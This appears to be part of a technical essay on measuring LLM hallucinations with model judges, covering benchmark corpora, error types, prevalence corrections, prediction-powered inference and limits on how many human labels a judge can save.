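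### Errors by recent models

Recent models still make blatant errors as well as subtle ones. AI-Radar reports that Opus 4.6 invented clinical protocols or tests that were not in the source documents, probably to give fuller answers. The other examples in this table come from the TRIVIA+ annotation guidelines and a worked example. The model that generated them is not named, but two concern events in the summer of 2024.

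| Source | Answer | RAGTruth type |
|---|---|---|
| The drug documents contain no such protocol or test | Gives a clinical protocol or test | Evident baseless information |
| A page dated 1 August 2024 gives a bank's share price as 39.53 "today" | The price on 8 August 2024 is 39.53 | Evident conflict |
| Gettysburg had the most casualties of any battle in the war | The battle caused over 50,000 casualties | Evident baseless information |
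| The US water polo team scored on 3 extra-player shots and took 22 shots in all | It scored on 3 of its 5 extra-player attempts | Subtle baseless information |
| Pete Docter defended making a fifth *Toy Story* film | Docter, Pixar's chief creative officer, defended it | Subtle baseless information |

(The right-hand column applies Niu and colleagues' definitions and does not come from the sources.)

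The water polo answer is hard to catch because its "5" may come from the final score of 5–4, given elsewhere in the same report. The casualty figure is close to historians' estimates, so a judge that relies on its own knowledge could easily pass it.

An evident error can also be hard to detect when the source is long. To confirm that a protocol is invented, a reader must check that it appears nowhere in the documents. Four in ten PlaceboBench answers have more than 55,000 characters of source text. In RAGTruth's question-answering task, annotators could do the same check by reading a page or less.

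These few examples can't show whether subtle errors are becoming more common. That would require counting each type of error in old and new models' answers to the same questions.

High error rates also occur outside medicine. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes Halluhard, a test with 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more from a simulated user. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without it. Models tested on Halluhard had to find their own sources, so their rates aren't comparable with those in PlaceboBench.

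### Real conversations from 2023

AuthenHallu is another recent test set not selected for detector disagreement, but its answers are old. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) took 400 dialogues, each with two questions and two replies, from a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots between April and August 2023. To choose them, the team removed creative writing and code, grouped the remaining dialogues by topic and took the most typical ones from each group.

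The task differs from checking faithfulness because there is usually no source text. A reply counts as hallucinated if it conflicts with known facts, with the user's request or with itself. When one user asked how to make amphetamines and received a description of the drug instead, the annotators labelled the reply a hallucination because it did not answer the question. The definition used for RAGTruth or TRIVIA+ would not cover this reply.

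Ren and colleagues found hallucinations in 31.4% of the 800 replies, and in 60% of those on mathematics. The best language model they tested as a detector had an F1 of 63.91%, compared with 48% for flagging every reply. Three annotators independently labelled half the dialogues, and the average F1 between their labels was 73.8%, about 10 points above the best model. The replies date from 2023, so newer generators can't explain the model's modest score.

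### Generator, length and subject

PlaceboBench differs from RAGTruth in too many ways to show why judges do badly on it. Its generators are about three years newer, its sources are many times longer, its subject is specialised, and a different team labelled it using different rules.

On TRIVIA+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a plain prompt did about as well on long texts as on short ones after adjusting for the hallucination rate, so length alone may not explain the low scores on PlaceboBench. But few of the sources in TRIVIA+ are as long as those that Azure's tool rejected, and length may affect RAGAS differently.

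A judge's scores can also vary widely between test sets whose answers come from models of the same period. Chen and colleagues ran their plain judge on Dolly (NC), a small set of answers by seven models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2. Its questions come from the same collection of web searches as RAGTruth's question-answering set, and the models are roughly the same age. The judge's balanced accuracy was 69% on Dolly and 82% on RAGTruth. On the newer answers in TRIVIA+, it was 77%. A 13-point gap between an old corpus and a new one is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the generators' age.

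A better test would have GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 answer the 69 PlaceboBench questions from the same documents. Annotators would label the old and new answers together, without knowing which model wrote which. If a judge then caught fewer of the new models' errors, the length of the sources and the subject couldn't explain the difference. To measure the effect of the subject, the same recent models could answer questions about equally long documents on everyday topics.

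Part of the work needs no new labels, because TRIVIA+ is public and contains 185 hallucinated answers by the commercial model and 718 by Mixtral. A plain judge needs no training data, so researchers could run it on all of these answers and compare its recall on the two models' errors, matching them by question where both models hallucinated.

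## What an outdated corpus does to a judge's reported accuracy

A judge may score lower on a newer corpus because the errors are harder to detect, because the annotators missed fewer of them, or because the builders kept difficult cases. A comparison can isolate one of these causes only if it holds the other two constant, and few corpora with natural errors allow that.

| Corpus | Generators | How the builders chose outputs | Labellers | Explanation it can isolate |
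|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact | Summarizers of about 2017 to 2020 | Pooled nine existing datasets | Crowd workers, trained annotators or researchers | Harder errors, in part: FRANK used the same labelling rules for all ages of model |
| RAGTruth | Six models of 2023 | Kept every response | Annotators with language degrees | Harder errors, in part: the same annotators read weak and strong models |
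| RAGTruth-Enhance and RAGTruth++ | The same six | Reused test answers | Two of the paper's authors; two annotators per answer | Missed labels |
| TofuEval meetings | Five models of 2023 | Kept every summary | Professional linguists | None |
| FaithBench | Ten models, nearly all of 2024 | Kept passages on which detectors disagreed | Students and engineers | None: models, selection and labels all differ from older corpora |
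| TRIVIA+ | Three models of 2023 and 2024 | Kept questions where one model's answer shared few words with the reference | Up to six trained annotators per answer | None so far |
| PlaceboBench | Seven recent models, up to 2026 | Kept every answer | Annotators for Blue Guardrails | None, but selection cannot explain its low scores |

The evidence is clearest for missed labels, because Enhance kept the answers and changed only the labels. The cleanest test of deliberate selection comes from Phang and colleagues, who filtered test sets for other language tasks. Evidence for harder errors comes from within FRANK and RAGTruth, whose newest models date from about 2020 and 2023. None of the corpora offers the same comparison for current models, so the size of the effect must be estimated from assumptions.

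### A change in the error mix

Suppose a judge catches 95% of evident errors and 45% of subtle ones, and passes 90% of faithful answers. In the old corpus, 80% of the hallucinated answers contain an evident error and 20% a subtle one. The judge's recall is therefore

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 45% = 85%

A newer generator makes the opposite mix, with 20% evident errors and 80% subtle ones. The same judge's recall is now

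0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 45% = 55%

Newer generators may also hallucinate less often. The right-hand column below adds a fall in the share of hallucinated answers from 40% to 10%.

| | Old corpus | New error mix | New mix, fewer hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers hallucinated | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Recall | 85% | 55% | 55% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
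| Precision | 85% | 79% | 38% |
| F1 | 85% | 65% | 45% |
| Plain accuracy | 88% | 76% | 86.5% |

Overall accuracy ends up almost unchanged, although the judge now misses nearly half the hallucinations. Precision falls mostly because hallucinations are rarer. Even with the old mix of errors, it would fall to 49% if 10% of answers were hallucinated.

The 50-point gap in recall between evident and subtle errors is an assumption, and the gap varies among real detectors. On RAGTruth's original labels, GPT-4-turbo found subtle conflicts almost as well as evident ones. If the gap were as small for whole answers, the same change in the mix of errors would lower its recall by less than 2 points. Recall would fall far more for the fine-tuned Llama, which found almost no subtle conflicts. The old mix is also uncertain, because RAGTruth's first annotators missed many subtle errors.

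### Correcting the flagged rate

In the invented example, the judge flags 55% of the new generator's hallucinated answers and 10% of its faithful ones. It therefore flags 14.5% of all answers, although only 10% are hallucinated. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and they usually correct for it with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply this formula to language-model judges.

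Let f be the flagged share, h the true hallucinated share, r the recall and s the specificity. The earlier formula for a leaderboard's flagged share becomes

f = (1 − s) + (r + s − 1) × h

and solving for h gives the correction:

h = (f + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

With the judge's actual recall on the new generator, the corrected rate is 0.045 / 0.45 = 10%, which is the true rate. With the 85% recall from the old corpus, it is 0.045 / 0.75 = 6%, which is 4 points too low. The uncorrected rate was 4.5 points too high.

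As long as specificity stays at 90%, the estimate for this generator will be 60% of the true rate (0.45 / 0.75). It would still show whether the generator improves over time, provided its error mix stays the same. But a comparison with an older generator could rank the two in the wrong order. If the older generator hallucinates in 8% of answers and still makes the old mix of errors, its estimate will be correct, and it will look worse than the new generator, whose true rate of 10% is estimated at 6%.

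Small errors in the assumed specificity also distort the estimated hallucination rate. If the judge passes only 88% of the new generator's faithful answers, a user who has the right recall but assumes a specificity of 90% will estimate a rate of 14% instead of 10%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real comparison in which a judge reversed the ranking of two models. On multiple-choice biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its Youden's J (recall plus specificity minus one) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed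 this false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

The judge in this experiment checked correctness, not faithfulness, but the formula is the same. Fiedler recommends reporting J for every model and the difference in J between models, each with an interval. That requires human labels for each model, so reusing old labels saves much less. Even this check can miss errors. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied and the judge's J did not differ clearly between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

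The formula can also give impossible answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. One of the judge's error rates for film recommendations came from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged nothing in a batch of automated transactions where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. If f is zero, the formula cannot give a result above zero, whatever the judge's recall.

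*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) contains a more careful application, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from scientific reviews were similar. The team measured recall on 70 labelled pairs and specificity on 94, and included the uncertainty of both in its intervals. It still had to assume that the two rates were constant across all 65,704 pairs.

### Verdicts as training labels

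Detector developers often train on a language model's verdicts because human labels cost too much, as Chen and colleagues point out. A judge that looked good on an old corpus can give them poor training data. These are the invented judge's verdicts on 1,000 of the new generator's answers:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evident error | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Subtle error | 36 | 44 | 80 |
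| Faithful | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 145 | 855 | 1,000 |

Of the 145 answers labelled as hallucinated, 90 (62%) are faithful, compared with 15% on the old corpus. Nearly half of the real errors are labelled faithful, and all but one of those are subtle. A detector trained on these labels could learn to accept subtle errors, because more of them are labelled "faithful" than "hallucinated".

Suppose the developer instead trains the next generator on the 855 answers that passed. The filter helps, since only 5.3% of these answers are hallucinated, about half the original rate. But 98% of the remaining errors are subtle, compared with 80% before. If the next generator reproduces them, an even larger share of its errors will be the kind the judge misses.

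The drop was smaller in the experiment with flawed labels on TRIVIA+, where the fine-tuned Mistral lost only 2 or 3 points of F1. But 35% of the answers in TRIVIA+ are hallucinated. At that rate, about 40% of the answers that Chen and colleagues' plain judge flags would be faithful. If only 10% of the answers were hallucinated, 76% of the flagged answers would be faithful.

### Labelling the current generator's answers

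The direct remedy is to draw a random sample of the current generator's answers and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed labellers the verdict, which the paper acknowledges pulls labels towards it. Blind labelling is expensive because a precise estimate of recall needs many labelled answers. If 10% of answers are hallucinated, a sample of 200 will include only about 20 hallucinated answers, and a measured recall of 55% could be off by 22 points either way. Reducing that to 10 points takes about 95 hallucinated answers, or 950 labelled answers in total. If two people each spend ten minutes on an answer at the $25 an hour that RAGTruth's annotators earned, labelling would cost about $7,900. Long medical or legal documents would cost much more.

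Labelling a larger share of the contested answers can give a more precise estimate from the same number of labels, provided each label is weighted by how many answers it represents. Suppose two detectors disagree on 2,000 of 10,000 answers, and annotators label 100 of those and 80 of the other 8,000.

| | Answers | Labelled | Found hallucinated | Each label represents | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
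| Contested | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 800 |
| Uncontested | 8,000 | 80 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | 180 | 42 | – | 1,000 |

The hallucination rate is 10% with the weights but would appear to be 23% without them. The weighted estimate is as precise as one from about 310 labels drawn at random. This gain in precision depends on the detectors rarely missing the same hallucinations. If half the hallucinations were in the uncontested answers, the same 180 labels would give only as much precision as about 165 random ones. This is a real risk, because FaithBench's detectors shared many of their misses. No one can reweight FaithBench itself to represent all the leaderboard's passages, because passages outside the filter had no chance of being labelled.

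An easier step is to report scores separately for each generator and error type. For existing corpora, researchers would mostly need to publish a breakdown of results they already have. Users could then weight the judge's recall on each error type to match the mix of errors their own generator makes. Users who don't know that mix could still put limits on the corrected rate. In the invented example, the corrected rate would be 5.3% if all the errors were evident and 12.9% if all were subtle, a range that contains the true 10%. The statistical method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also allows for such differences. It includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and lets them vary between groups of outputs.

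Breakdowns have two weaknesses. First, the groups can be small. RAGTruth's test set has only about 90 hallucinated answers from its two OpenAI models combined, so a recall figure for them could be off by 10 points. Second, a newer model's subtle errors may be harder to catch than an older model's, which would make the old recall for subtle errors out of date too.

### Combining human labels with verdicts

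Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-labelled sample to correct a judge's verdicts on a much larger set of answers. It does not need the judge's recall or specificity:

1. The judge checks all the answers.
2. People label a random sample of them.
3. The difference between the judge's flagged share and the human share in that sample shows how far the judge is off.
4. Subtracting this difference from the flagged share of the full set gives the estimate.

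Suppose the judge flags 14.5% of 50,000 answers. In a random sample of 200, it flags 30 (15%), and people find hallucinations in 21 (10.5%). The judge's rate is 4.5 points too high on the sample, so subtracting 4.5 points from 14.5% gives an estimate of 10% for the full set.

This removes the judge's bias but can add noise. The table gives each method's standard error, the typical distance between its estimate and the true rate, when humans have labelled 200 new answers and the judge has checked a very large number.

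| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Counting the human labels and ignoring the judge | 2.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction, with error rates from the 200 labels | 5.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 2.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 2.0 |

Plain PPI does worse here than ignoring the judge. The tuned version, PPI++, scales the judge's contribution to minimise noise, and for this judge it keeps only about a third of that contribution. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worst because it divides by a small J, which magnifies every error in the measured specificity.

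In Fiedler's tests, PPI++ was the most reliable method. It correctly put Gemma ahead in biology but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with a 95% interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

### How many labels a judge can save

A tuned estimate only slightly better than ignoring the judge may seem a poor return on 50,000 verdicts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no other unbiased method could do better with the same data. They considered a random sample of human labels combined with any number of yes-or-no verdicts. The verdicts can make each human label worth at most

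1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and human labels. In the notation used above, with J = r + s − 1,

ρ² = J² × h(1 − h) / (f(1 − f))

Their main theorem applies when a judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so adding the judge's verdicts, however many there are, makes each human label worth at most two human labels used without the judge.

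For faithfulness, the model is "right" when its answer is faithful, so the theorem applies whenever the judge's plain accuracy is no higher than a detector would get by passing every answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, and a judge catches them all but also flags 100 faithful ones. The judge makes as many mistakes as the generator, half its flags are wrong, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge instead misses 50 hallucinations and flags 50 faithful answers, that value drops to 1.25.

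| | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of passing every answer | Most that each human label can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented judge, old corpus | 88% | 60% | 2.3 |
| Invented judge, new generator | 86.5% | 90% | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on TRIVIA+ | 75% | 65% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 on 320 FACTS Grounding answers | 72% | 79% | 1.1 |

(The right-hand column is calculated from each judge's recall and specificity.)

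An outdated corpus thus also exaggerates how much human work a judge can save. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a formula for planning such studies. To match the precision of 200 human labels, a study that also uses a judge needs at least 200 × (1 − ρ²) human labels, with ρ² estimated from a pilot. A planner who used the old corpus as the pilot would label 88 answers. With the new generator, those 88 labels would give only the precision of about 103 human labels without a judge, and the study would need 171 to reach its target.

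The theorem assumes that people correctly label a simple random sample. It applies to estimates of an average, such as a hallucination rate, and not to whether a judge is good enough to block individual bad answers. It also assumes yes-or-no verdicts, though Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference with graded scores.

Their experiments suggest that the gain is usually less than a factor of two. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, yes-or-no verdicts made one label worth more than two labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot answers, GPT-4's verdicts never doubled a label's value. Graded scores from Llama 3.1 405B did slightly better, with a gain just above two when it judged the weaker Llama-3-70B.

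One way round the limit is to sample more heavily where the judge is uncertain and reweight the labels, much as in the example with contested answers. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) do this in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*. They estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 for about 40% of the cost of using expensive labels alone, a saving of more than a factor of two. But the expensive labels came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, not people, and the team had trained the cheap judge to predict them. Another of their tests is closer to hallucination detection, using human labels for whether an answer was correct and supported by a document. There, choosing uncertain cases was only slightly better than choosing at random. The gain would often have been much larger if the team had known exactly where the judge was wrong, so the main obstacle is identifying which verdicts are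 likely to be wrong.

Dividing the answers into groups brings limited gains. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Effective Hybrid Evaluation of Language Models*, combine prediction-powered inference with stratified sampling. When Dorner and colleagues tested the combination on leading models, adding the judge's verdicts to ordinary stratified sampling rarely did more than halve the number of human labels needed. In Kim's calculations, labelling more heavily where the judge is weak saves up to 12.9% of the human labels if the judge is very good on one group and poor on the other (ρ² of 0.8 and 0.1), but barely 2% if the difference is moderate (0.6 and 0.3).

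The other way around the limit is to use a judge that makes far fewer mistakes than the generator, which is possible if checking an answer is much easier than writing one. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with a fraction ε of the generator's mistakes can make each label worth at most 2/ε labels. To need only a tenth as many labels, the judge must therefore make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the generator. For a generator that hallucinates in 10% of its answers, the judge could be wrong on at most 2% of them, and for one that hallucinates in 3%, on at most 0.6%. RAGTruth's annotators disagreed on 8% of responses, so labels of that quality could not confirm that a judge was accurate enough.
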